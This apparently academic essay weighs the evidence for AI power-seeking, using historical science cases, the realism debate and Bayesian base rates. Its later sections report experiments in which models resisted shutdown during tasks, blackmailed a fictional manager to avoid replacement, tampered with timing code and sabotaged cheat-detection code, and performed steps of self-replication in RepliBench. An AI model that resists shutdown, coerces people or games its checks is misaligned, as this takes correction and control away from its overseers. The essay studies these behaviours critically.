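The medical cases are the easier pair to tell apart. At the 1846 death rate, Semmelweis's clinic would have lost about 405 mothers in 1848, but it lost 45. Deaths also roughly halved in the neighbouring clinic, where the midwives handled no corpses, so handwashing may not account for the whole fall. But a ninefold drop soon after a deliberate change is strong evidence that handwashing helped, even though the particles were still unexplained and Pasteur did not identify the bacterium until 1879. Philosophers still disagree about whether Semmelweis had established his claim before anyone accepted a mechanism. According to Wilde,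 they use the same episode to support opposite conclusions about the Russo–Williamson thesis.

Doctors who prescribed the heart drugs had measured their effect on heartbeats but not on deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo, only in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 taking the placebo. The death rate was more than twice as high among patients taking the drugs, even though the drugs had suppressed irregular beats as the mechanism required.

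The two geological cases are harder to separate without hindsight. Kelvin had by far the better physics. If a solid Earth began at a uniform temperature T above that of its surface and has cooled by conduction ever since, its age is

$$t=\frac{T^2}{\pi\kappa G^2}$$

G is how fast the temperature rises with depth near the surface, and κ is how quickly heat spreads through rock. With values close to Kelvin's (3,900°C, 0.0365°C per metre and 37 square metres per year), this gives 98 million years. Kelvin widened his estimate into a range to allow for uncertainty in these values, then narrowed it in 1897 to between 20 and 40 million years.

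But the formula assumes that heat moves through the deep interior no more easily than through surface rock. In 1895, Kelvin's former assistant John Perry showed that if heat moves more easily there, the Earth could be billions of years old, because heat from far below would keep the temperature gradient near the surface steep for much longer. Kelvin's error bars covered uncertainty about the numbers in his model but not about whether the model itself was right.

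Wegener's critics made something like the opposite mistake. The physicist Harold Jeffreys was right that the forces Wegener proposed could not move a continent, but it didn't follow that nothing could. The rocks and fossils still needed an explanation. The critics' doubts were not foolish, because they could explain the fossils by saying that animals had crossed land bridges that later sank. Most geologists accepted drift only in the 1960s, when they found matching magnetic stripes on both sides of the mid-ocean ridges.

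A careful observer at the time could have noticed that Wegener had several kinds of evidence, while Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age depended on an assumption about its interior that nobody could check. If one kind of Wegener's evidence had turned out to be mistaken, he would still have had most of it. Changing Kelvin's assumption could multiply his estimate by more than forty.

Early writers on AI risk had a plausible mechanism but no observations of AI. This made their position more like that of Kelvin or the heart doctors than that of Wegener and Semmelweis, who had observations but no accepted mechanism. People who compare instrumental convergence to Wegener's theory tend to overlook this difference.

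We can't use these four cases to estimate how often such theories succeed, because famous cases are a selected sample. We remember Semmelweis, for example, because he was right. Suppose scientists made 100 surprising claims without a mechanism, 10 of which were true, and historians wrote about 8 of the true ones and 2 of the false ones. Then 80% of the claims people read about would be true, compared with 10% of all the claims made. Estimating the real success rate requires the record of past theories as a whole.

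### Grading the evidence for each part

Some doctors conclude from cases like CAST that medicine should ignore reasoning about mechanisms. They also cite the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts so that they wouldn't choke on vomit, which sounded sensible but was later shown to have led to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths. Parkkinen and colleagues reply that in many of these cases nobody had evaluated the evidence for the mechanism, and there was little more than a compelling story. For the heart drugs in CAST, they say, there was little reason to think that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths.

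They recommend grading the evidence for each part of a mechanism separately. Their book has seven grades: established, provisionally established, arguable, speculative, arguably false, provisionally ruled out and ruled out. A part deserves a high grade if several independent methods detect it and researchers understand how those methods can go wrong. It deserves a lower one if the main evidence for it is an analogy with another field, or if some other process could counteract it.

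To apply this to power-seeking, we have to split it into parts. The usual argument needs five links:

1. Training produces goals that reach beyond the task.
2. The system plans towards those goals.
3. It recognises power as a means to them.
4. No competing value or restraint outweighs this.
5. It has an opportunity.

The evidence for some of these is far better than for others, and a single grade for the whole chain would hide this.

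### Goals that reach beyond the task

The usual reason to expect such goals is what Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment. Its premises are that people will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would likely pursue some things far enough to disempower humanity. If both are true, so is Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from two ways training can go wrong.

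One is reward misspecification, in which developers accidentally reward behaviour they don't want. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. Its developers rewarded it for points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead. Thorstad mentions another case, in which developers rewarded an agent for minimizing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head.

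In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the system learns a goal that fits it only in the situations that came up during training. One system learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and picked up shields for protection. When researchers put it in a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

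The shields and keys began as means to an end in training, but the system came to pursue them even when they were no use. If money, access or computing power helped with enough training tasks, a network might learn to collect them in the same way. It could then seek power without planning to, and without recognising what power is for. The five-link chain is only one route to power-seeking, so breaking it wouldn't block the others. Bales and colleagues note that people might also simply build systems with power-seeking goals.

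Thorstad answers that these examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the kind of misalignment needed for a catastrophe. A language model has learned from an enormous range of human writing and understands what people mean, so developers don't have to write its goals as a crude formula. When he suggested to GPT-4o that it might collect keys and leave the chests closed, its reply described this as a poor strategy. He also expects broader training to make goals less likely to misgeneralise, much as wider experience does in people.

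As with the question about curing cancer, GPT-4o's answer doesn't show how a system would act. The boat went in circles because training strengthened whatever earned points, not because it had misunderstood an instruction to win. This can also happen to a system that understands the instruction perfectly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by tampering with the code that timed its work. When METR asked whether the user had wanted this, o3 answered no.

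Thorstad's answer still deserves some weight, because training a system to act on values it already understands may be easier than teaching it those values from scratch. But the answer gives much more support to the claim that developers could give such a system good goals than to the claim that they will.

The most relevant recent evidence may come from Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They gave a model documents that described how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where it could do so. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including sabotaging code meant to detect the cheating. When they told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

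So training can produce tendencies that reach well beyond the task. Nobody can yet predict which ones will appear, or whether they will amount to stable goals that last from one task to the next. Changing a few words had a large effect on the result, which suggests that the missing part of this link matters a great deal. Bales and colleagues also describe a dispute about whether goals are necessary at all. Joe Carlsmith argues that pursuing goals is so useful for complex tasks that it might emerge in training without anyone intending it. Eric Drexler argues that people can and should build advanced AI systems without goals of this kind.

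### Planning and recognising the use of power

We have direct evidence of a small amount of planning. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, it had internal representations of words that could end that line, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted one for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". Tests like these, which change a part and find the predicted change in the result, improve a sketch of a mechanism.

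But a line of verse is only about ten words long. Present AI agents carry out much longer tasks, so something must keep the work on course, though part of that could be the notes and reasoning they write along the way. Their success shows that they can work towards goals people give them, but not that they plan towards goals of their own that outlast the task. Current methods for looking inside networks cannot yet trace behaviour over tasks that long.

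Recognising power as a means probably has the strongest evidence of the five parts. Language models learn from text that includes history, business advice and Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, and they can explain why money or continued operation would help with nearly any project. In experiments by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025), several models also wrote out such reasoning about their own situation when they learned that someone planned to replace them. The researchers designed the situation to bring this out, so it is unclear how often a system would think of power when nothing in the task suggests it.

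### Restraint and opportunity

Thorstad's main objection to Goal Pursuit, that agents value other things, applies at this point in the chain. Developers train models to be honest, avoid harm and stay within their instructions. Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained o3 to reason about written rules against secretly breaking its instructions. After the training, o3 secretly broke its instructions in 0.4% of their tests, down from 13%. However, it also commented more often that someone might be testing it, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

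This shows that training can change how often a model restrains itself, at least in tests. It doesn't show whether the restraint would last if the model became much more capable, faced an unusual situation or had much more to gain. That is also hard to check, because a schemer would show the same restraint in tests.

The last link concerns the world as well as the system. Bales and colleagues describe three ways AI systems could gain enough power to be dangerous. A system could be much more capable than people at, say, hacking or persuasion. There could be so many copies of a system that their number matters more than the ability of each one. Or people could hand power to AI systems because they are useful, as when an army lets AI control its drones, which would require neither a takeover nor exceptional ability.

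For the first two, researchers have begun to test the steps separately. The UK's AI Security Institute (2025) used a set of tests called RepliBench to check whether models could copy themselves and keep running outside their developers' control. The models could rent computing power and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that kept running reliably. Newer models are more capable, so these results are now more useful as a list of the steps involved than as a description of current limits. Nobody knows whether a system that managed every step could keep its power once people noticed and tried to take it back.

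With the seven-grade scale, a reasonable grading might be:

| Link | What the evidence supports best | What is missing | Grade for the link as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals beyond the task | Training can produce broad tendencies that nobody intended | Which ones appear, and whether they last | Arguable |
| Planning towards them | Planning over short stretches, and long work on assigned tasks | Planning towards goals that outlast the task | Arguable |
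| Recognising power as a means | Models can explain and apply the reasoning | How often they do so unprompted | Provisionally established |
| No stronger value or restraint | Training changes how often models restrain themselves | Whether restraint holds when much more is at stake | Speculative |
| Opportunity | Models can perform some of the steps | Whether a system could keep its power against opposition | Speculative for a takeover, higher for small gains |

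Others could reasonably rate several of these a grade higher or lower. The table is most useful for showing where the argument is weak. For instance, a better argument that power is useful would strengthen only the third link, which already has the best support.

### Reversing an effect or changing its size

A gap in the mechanism is usually harmless if the missing part could only make the effect somewhat larger or smaller, but damaging if it could reverse or remove the effect. The drugs in CAST caused deaths because, although they prevented some irregular heartbeats, they could also set off fatal ones in damaged hearts. Nothing in the doctors' account of the mechanism ruled out this reversal. With aspirin, the unknown chemistry couldn't have reversed the effect, because doctors had already seen the drug relieve pain.

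To apply the rule, one can try to describe a specific, believable way of filling the gap that would reverse the effect. This is easy for self-improvement, which is on Bostrom's list. Peter Salib, whose argument Bales and colleagues cite, points out that an AI system might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. The system would then have a reason to avoid improving itself, and that reason would be stronger the more clearly it understood the problem.

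A reversal is harder to find in the links about planning and opportunity than in the link about restraint. A system that plans badly or has few chances will gain less power than one that plans well and has many, but extra skill and chances are unlikely to make a power-seeking system seek less power. Restraint could reverse the effect because, if a system wants people to be able to correct it, greater ability could make it better at staying correctable. The link about goals could also remove the effect, if training produces goals that end with the task. Gaps in the links about restraint and goals should therefore lower confidence in power-seeking the most, and research on those links could change it the most.

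The direction might also differ from one system to another. Parkkinen and colleagues describe dalcetrapib, a drug meant to reduce heart disease by changing the balance of cholesterol in the blood. A large trial found no significant effect, but later researchers found that the drug seemed to help one genetic group and harm another. An average across AI models trained in different ways could be just as misleading.

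Kelvin's mistake shows that a change in size can be damaging too. Even with heat moving faster inside the Earth, the planet was still cooling, but his estimate of its age was wrong by a factor of at least eleven, even at the top of his range. So the rule has to account for any threshold in the claim. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that someone expects a certain kind of AI system to seek extra power in 4% of its opportunities, and thinks the missing parts of the mechanism could make this four times higher or lower. The true figure would then be between 1% and 16%. That gap hardly matters to the claim that such systems sometimes seek power, but it matters a great deal to the claim that they do so more than 10% of the time. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit has a very high threshold, so even a gap that changes only the size of the tendency could make that claim false.

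## Using the scientific realism debate to set a starting credence

Applying Bayes' rule requires a starting credence. Four famous historical cases can't supply one for instrumental convergence, because famous cases aren't typical. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what the record of science as a whole implies for theories about unobservable things. They haven't agreed on a number, but their debate shows which assumptions it depends on.

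Scientific realists think the best-confirmed theories are approximately true, including what they say about unobservable things such as electrons. Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, describes realism more modestly as the view that science "seeks the truth and sometimes finds it". Antirealists think a theory's success gives much less reason to believe in its unobservable parts. Researchers have to infer the goals of a trained network, if it has any, from other evidence, as they do with electrons.

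### Theories that seem too successful to be false

In 1818, Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a competition at the French Academy of Sciences. One of the judges, Siméon Poisson, worked out that if Fresnel was right, there should be a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc. Poisson thought this was absurd. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot.

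Hilary Putnam's no-miracles argument (1975) says that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Realists usually apply it only to novel predictions, meaning facts that weren't used to build the theory, because anyone can adjust a theory to fit facts they already know. Precision also matters, because a very precise prediction would be very hard to get right by luck. *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender 2004) gives the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, which predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism to better than one part in a billion.

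Instrumental convergence has had some novel predictive success. Omohundro predicted in 2008 that AI systems would tend to protect themselves, and researchers have since run experiments in which language models tried to avoid being replaced. But he didn't say how often this would happen or in what kind of system, and a prediction that loose could easily come true even if the theory behind it were false. A rival theory, that the models imitate the people whose writing they learned from, would also explain the behavior, since people protect themselves too.

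Suppose the prediction had an 80% chance of coming true if the theory was right and a 40% chance if it was wrong. Its success would double the odds, raising a credence of 0.3 to only about 0.46. The success of a prediction that the rival theory contradicts would raise the credence much more. For example, researchers might train an agent in a simulated world that contains no human writing, then find that it disables its off switch in a situation where doing so had never earned it a reward.

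### Theories that succeeded and were false

Fresnel thought light was a wave in the ether, a substance that filled all of space. Physicists no longer believe the ether exists. Larry Laudan (1981) listed about a dozen theories that were successful in their time but described things that don't exist, such as caloric, a fluid that was supposed to be heat. He claimed that for every highly successful past theory that now seems to describe real things, one could find half a dozen successful ones that don't. Antirealists infer that today's successful theories will probably turn out to be false too, an argument called the pessimistic induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces the dispute back to Paris in the 1890s, when critics of science, including Leo Tolstoy, said theories were too short-lived to show what the world is really like.

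Laudan's list may not be representative. Ludwig Fahrbach pointed out in 2011 that scientists had abandoned every theory on it more than 100 years earlier. Moti Mizrahi instead sampled theories at random from Oxford reference works on physics, chemistry, biology and the history of science. Mizrahi (2017), in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, later used data from JSTOR, an archive of academic journals, and from the publisher Springer, and argued that the evidence conflicts with the view that the history of science is a graveyard of abandoned theories. Random sampling is better than choosing examples, but reference books are an odd source because their editors leave out thousands of failed theories that nobody needs to look up.

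John Norton objects in *Realism* that the pessimistic induction discounts the evidence for present theories without examining it. This is a good defence of well-supported theories, such as the theory of atoms. It is a weaker defence of instrumental convergence, because that claim has less evidence behind it.

Scientists can also abandon a theory that isn't badly wrong. K. Brad Wray argues in *Discarded theories* (2019) that every theory represents only part of the world, and that scientists eventually become interested in other parts. For example, researchers might stop talking about instrumental convergence because a detailed theory of training became more useful, even if capable systems did tend to seek power. We therefore shouldn't treat the chance that a theory will last as the chance that its predictions are correct.

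### Why both arguments need a base rate

Colin Howson argued in 2000 that the no-miracles argument ignores the base rate, the share of theories that are true in the first place. Suppose that true theories succeed 95% of the time and false ones 5% of the time. Here is what would happen to 10,000 theories with two different base rates (all the numbers are illustrative):

| | 1% of theories are true | 30% of theories are true |
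|---|---|---|
| True theories that succeed | 95 | 2,850 |
| False theories that succeed | 495 | 350 |
| Chance that a successful theory is true | 95/590, or about 16% | 2,850/3,200, or about 89% |

Success multiplies the odds that a theory is true by 19 in both columns, so it is equally strong evidence in each. But concluding that a successful theory is probably true also requires assuming that true theories aren't too rare, which antirealists deny.

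Magnus and Callender show that the pessimistic induction has the same problem. Suppose Laudan was right that six out of seven successful past theories were false. At least two explanations fit that record equally well. One is that false theories succeed only 5% of the time, but fewer than 1% of past theories were true. Another is that false theories succeed about 63% of the time, and 10% of past theories were true. If better methods have since raised the base rate of true theories to 30%, a successful theory today has an 89% chance of being true on the first explanation, but only a 39% chance on the second.

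*The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* replies that people commit this fallacy only when they ignore a base rate they have access to, and nobody has access to this one. That may clear realists of the fallacy, but someone who wants a credence still needs a number to start from.

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann offered a more useful reply in 2018. They argued that we can sometimes estimate the base rate from how often theories in a field succeed. If T means that a theory is true and S that it succeeds, then

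$$P(T)=\frac{P(S)-P(S\mid\neg T)}{P(S\mid T)-P(S\mid\neg T)}$$

If 95% of true theories and 5% of false ones succeed, as before, then a field in which 30% of theories succeed must have a base rate of true theories of 0.25/0.90, or about 28%. A successful theory in that field then has an 88% chance of being true. Even if only 10% of theories succeeded, the chance would be 53%.

*How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?* (Nyström, 2025) defends this reply against the philosopher Florian Boge, who asks why the success of Newton's mechanics should have led anyone to expect general relativity to succeed, just because both are physics. Nyström answers that if all we know about a new theory is its field, its chance of success is our best estimate of that field's success rate, and every earlier success should raise the estimate. People who know of a relevant difference can use it,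 but they have to say what it is.

Boge also notes that rival theories can't all be true. Suppose a field's theories fall into ten equally large groups, and theories in different groups contradict each other. At most 10% can be true. If 30% succeed, false theories must succeed at least 23% of the time, and a successful theory has at most a 32% chance of being true. Nyström accepts this reasoning but thinks it counts against the assumption that false theories rarely succeed, an assumption Dawid and Hartmann never claimed to have proved. This seems right, but realists still have to defend that assumption.

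To set a starting credence for instrumental convergence, we would need to know how often theories about advanced AI succeed. Very few have been seriously tested, and people mostly remember the predictions that seem to have come true. Nyström concedes that with so few results, the estimate of the success rate will depend heavily on what each person already believed.

Magnus and Callender recommend looking at the evidence for particular things instead of arguing about all theories at once. Physicists looking for the W particle needed to know how often other processes would produce similar-looking events, and they could calculate this from theories they had tested separately. AI researchers can do something similar. If a model copies itself to another server in 3 out of 100 runs when someone plans to replace it, we need to know how often it copies itself when nobody plans to. If that is also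 3 in 100, the copying is hardly any evidence of self-preservation.

### Believing only part of a theory

Fresnel's theory of light succeeded even though the ether it assumed doesn't exist. Worrall (1989) tried to explain this by pointing out that Fresnel's equations for reflected and refracted light survived in Maxwell's later theory of electromagnetism. Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about some of the relations between its properties. Structural realists therefore accept a successful theory's claims about such relations, but not its claims about the nature of the things related.

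A structural realist might trust the claim that systems good at bringing about outcomes tend to keep their options open, while doubting that they contain anything like a final goal. Researchers could keep that relation even if they stopped describing networks in terms of goals. But Worrall's case for structural realism relied on exact equations that had already made successful predictions. The exact relations behind instrumental convergence come from theorems about ideal agents, and they have no comparable record of predicting how trained systems behave.

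Stathis Psillos (1999) defended a different kind of selective realism, on which we should believe the parts of a theory that its successful predictions depended on. For instance, he argued that Pierre-Simon Laplace's accurate calculation of the speed of sound didn't depend on heat being a fluid, although Laplace believed it was. But it's much easier to identify the essential parts after we know which ones were false.

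Psillos's approach is still useful for instrumental convergence. To predict that a model will sometimes resist replacement, we need only assume that it can recognize that replacement would interrupt its current task, and that it sometimes acts on this. The model doesn't need consistent preferences or a goal that lasts beyond the task. The successful predictions so far therefore support the claim that models do some means-ends reasoning much more than they support Bostrom's picture of an agent with a fixed final goal. The argument for catastrophe depends more on Bostrom's picture than on the claim about means-ends reasoning.

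Bas van Fraassen (1980) distinguished accepting a theory from believing it. Someone who accepts a theory believes that it's right about everything observable and commits to working with it. Believing the theory also requires thinking that it's right about what nobody can observe. On this view, someone could accept instrumental convergence and use it to design safety tests without believing that any network has goals.

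Accepting a theory in this sense still takes a lot of confidence, because the theory has to be right about future observations as well as past ones. An AI system seizing a power station would be observable. If instrumental convergence predicts such events, someone who doubts they will happen can use the theory as a working hypothesis but can't accept it in van Fraassen's sense. Most of the uncertainty about instrumental convergence comes from the gap between the systems people have observed and much more capable ones that don't exist yet. The realism debate is mainly about the gap between observable and unobservable things, so its lessons apply to AI only by analogy.

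### Rivals that nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford (2006) argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories about as well as the ones they held. Physicists in 1800 preferred Newton's theory of gravity to every rival they knew, but their observations fitted general relativity just as well. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, thinks this problem of unconceived alternatives gives antirealists a richer position than the pessimistic induction does, because it explains why science falls short when it does.

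The problem is worse in a young field. Few early writers on AI risk expected that the first broadly capable systems would learn mainly by predicting human text, so they had little reason to theorize about how such systems would behave. They may have missed other possibilities that matter just as much.

However, unconceived alternatives should lower our credence in a theory more than our credence in what it predicts. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has a credence of 0.6 that capable AI systems will be planners with lasting goals, and 0.4 that they will act mostly from habits and personas. They put the probability that such systems would commonly seek power at 0.7 if the first theory is right and 0.2 if the second is, so their overall credence in power-seeking is 0.5. They then set aside 0.3 for theories nobody has thought of, reduce their credence in the other two in proportion, and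 guess that the probability of power-seeking is 0.3 if one of the unknown theories is right. Their credence in the planner theory falls from 0.6 to 0.42, but their credence in power-seeking falls only from 0.5 to 0.44.

### When a failed search for rivals counts as evidence

Sometimes scientists look hard for rivals to a theory and find none. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) proves that this can raise the probability that the theory fits all observations, past and future, even before anyone has tested it. Its example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass. Physicists were confident that experiments would confirm it, partly because nobody had found another way to explain the existing data. The paper doesn't claim that a failed search raises the probability that a theory is true of unobservable things.

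The proof requires roughly the following conditions:

- The more rivals there are, the less likely it is that scientists have already found the right theory.
- The more rivals there are, the less likely it is that a search will fail. A harder problem makes failure more likely.
- If we already knew how many rivals there were, the failed search would give us no further information about the theory.
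- How hard the problem is doesn't depend on how many rivals there are. (Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, generalizes the proof beyond this condition.)
- We aren't already certain how many rivals there are, or that there are infinitely many.

These conditions are fairly weak, but the support can be weak too. As Dawid and colleagues point out, a failed search may show mainly that the problem is too hard for us. Suppose someone thinks that a theory is equally likely to have few rivals or many, and that the theory has a 60% chance of being right if there are few and 10% if there are many. Their starting credence is 0.35. They also think that rivals are equally likely to be easy or hard to find. A search fails 10% of the time if there are many rivals and they are easy to find, and 90% of the time otherwise. After a failed search, their credence in the theory rises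 from 0.35 to 0.42, but their credence that rivals are hard to find rises from 0.5 to 0.64. If they had known from the start that rivals were easy to find, their credence in the theory would have risen to 0.55. (These numbers are illustrative.)

Critics have also questioned how much the argument proves. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, thinks it can't persuade an empiricist who doesn't already accept that a theory can gain support without being tested. Tushar Menon argued that it gives a theory significant support only for someone who starts with implausible opinions about how many rivals the theory has. Dawid replied, in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, that those opinions are plausible in a field where similar theories keep passing their tests, because its scientists probably aren't overlooking many rivals.

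This is a problem for instrumental convergence. Dawid and colleagues note that philosophical theories have no record of passing tests, and instrumental convergence began as something close to one. For a long time, few people looked for rivals to it, and people have found some, including the view that trained systems act mostly from habits. The argument works better for Goal Realization, because it's hard to think of a plausible world in which resources and continued existence are useless for most goals.

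### Claims that will last

The philosopher Peter Vickers has proposed a test for claims that future scientists won't overturn. According to Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, a claim is future-proof if it meets two criteria:

- The relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse.
- At least 95% of that community would call the claim a scientific fact.

In *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Vickers says that no claim with a 95% consensus in a large, international and diverse scientific community has ever been overturned. His examples include the claims that humans evolved from fish and that oxygen atoms are heavier than hydrogen atoms. He expects most antirealists to accept such examples, in some cases because we can be confident that there are no plausible rivals left to think of. A consensus this strong is probably hard to reach without a great deal of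 evidence, so outsiders can use it to judge evidence they couldn't examine themselves. But few scientific communities were large, international and diverse before the twentieth century, so the record is weaker evidence than "ever" suggests.

Instrumental convergence clearly fails the second criterion, because informed people still dispute it. This rules out near-certainty but little else. In 1930, continental drift would also have failed, though its central claim was later accepted, and so would many theories that were rightly abandoned.

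### Choosing a reference class

To use a base rate, we have to decide what kind of claim instrumental convergence is. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Any claim belongs to many classes, and the share of true claims differs between them:

| Reference class | Possible base rate | Why it may not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that meet Vickers's criteria | Over 99% | People still dispute instrumental convergence |
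| Highly successful past theories, on Laudan's estimate | About 14% | Instrumental convergence hasn't had comparable success |
| Tendencies that theorists predicted from incentives, in economics and biology | 50% | AI systems may not respond to incentives as people and animals do |
| Predictions that a new technology would cause a catastrophe | 1% | Earlier technologies couldn't make plans |

The last two base rates are invented, and nobody seems to have counted either class carefully. Magnus and Callender doubt that there is a neutral way to count theories, so even a careful count might not help. They ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were, given that different people held different versions at different times.

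There is another reason not to rely on the record of physics. *Towards a Philosophy of Science of the Artificial* argues that scientific realism fits awkwardly with things people design, because what researchers believe affects what they build. Electrons behave the same way whatever physicists believe about them. But if AI developers believe their systems will tend to seek power, they may train them not to, which could make the prediction false.

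It's better to choose a class for each version of the claim than to look for one that fits them all. The record of predictions from incentives is most relevant to Goal Pursuit, and the record of predicted catastrophes to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Reasonable people could then start with quite different credences before looking at any tests on AI systems:

| Claim | Defensible starting credences | What pulls people towards the low end | What pulls people towards the high end |
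|---|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | 0.85 to 0.99 | Doubts about what "promote" means and about extreme resources | Long experience of people and organizations |
| Goal Pursuit | 0.2 to 0.7 | Costs, competing values and unconceived alternatives | The success of means-ends reasoning in explaining other agents |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | 0.01 to 0.2 | The number of further steps it requires | The possibility that training produces lasting goals and weak restraint |

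These ranges are judgements, not calculations from historical counts. Someone whose credence falls outside them isn't necessarily irrational, but should be able to name the evidence or argument that justifies the difference. For example, someone with a credence of 0.0001 in Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would need a strong reason to think that training almost never produces such goals.

The starting credence matters most while evidence is scarce. Suppose one person starts at 0.01 and another at 0.2, and both see a test result that is five times as likely if the claim is true. They end up at about 0.05 and 0.56, so only the second person thinks the claim is more likely true than false. After a total of four independent results of that strength, they would be at about 0.86 and 0.99. Results from similarly trained models would move both people less, because those results wouldn't be independent.

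## Testing the claim on present AI systems

Since 2025, researchers have run many tests in which an AI agent could do better at something by avoiding shutdown, or by taking resources that nobody had said it could use. Most of these tests are about Goal Pursuit, and they bear on two versions of it:

- Narrow: AI agents will avoid shutdown or gather resources when this helps with the task in front of them, sometimes against their instructions.
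- General: AI agents will tend to do these things across many tasks, even when the present task gives them no reason to.

Good evidence for the narrow version of the claim can be almost irrelevant to the general version. For example, a builder who takes a neighbour's ladder without asking has shown that he will break a rule to finish a roof, but not that he has a general habit of acquiring ladders.

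### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known shutdown experiments in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the design. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to call up each new one. Partway through, the model received a message that the next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

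In that version, nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown. When a user's message told them to, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the message said to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task, but fell to 2% when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, however, reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% despite more stringent prompting. Palisade varied both the wording and the position of the instruction, so a model's resistance rate means little without the exact prompt.

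Researchers at Google suspected that the models were confused about which instruction came first. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how they rebuilt the experiment and read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it worked. When the model didn't comply, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least save its answers. The researchers then changed what it was told:

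| Version of the experiment | Runs | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 1,000 | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 1,000 | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, with an explanation of how to comply | 1,000 | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 1,000 | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 1,000 | 100% |

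These researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even looking at a file first, so the 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's figures. The clarified instructions also worked every time on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than Google's, even in Google's version of the experiment, which is further evidence that the wording matters a lot.

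The fourth row is the most informative. A model that valued its survival for its own sake should have resisted being wiped more often than being interrupted, but the threat of being wiped made no visible difference. The model could still have a weak preference for survival, since a model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would have about a 5% chance of showing no resistance in 1,000 runs.

People who discussed the result disagreed about what it means for instrumental convergence. One participant distinguished narrow from general convergence, and argued that instruction-following and the narrow version were enough to explain everything in the experiment. Another replied that this was the reasoning people had worried about all along. On this view, the model recognises that staying on is useful but doesn't consider that a strong enough reason to override a clear instruction, and developers can't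 write a clear instruction against every harmful action that might be useful. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) similarly attributes such behaviour to goal-directed activity combined with tools and awareness of the situation, without any survival instinct.

Both sides seem partly right. The experiment supports the narrow version but barely supports the general one. However, the two versions would coincide for an agent whose task was "make this company succeed over the next ten years", because almost any shutdown would interrupt that task. How worrying narrow convergence is therefore depends on how long-term and broad future agents' goals are.

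### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that a manager plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to reveal the affair in 96 of 100 runs.

Some models also resorted to blackmail when the only threat was replacement and their assigned goal didn't conflict with the company's plans. The narrow version doesn't easily explain this, because a model that cares only about its goal has much less reason to resist if its successor would presumably work towards the same goal. The result fits better with a model that values its own continuation, or with one that is imitating what a cornered employee would do in a thriller.

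Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. We might expect the opposite from a model that was only playing along with a story. However, the runs were not randomly assigned to these groups, and a model may also reason more carefully in the runs where it notices a test.

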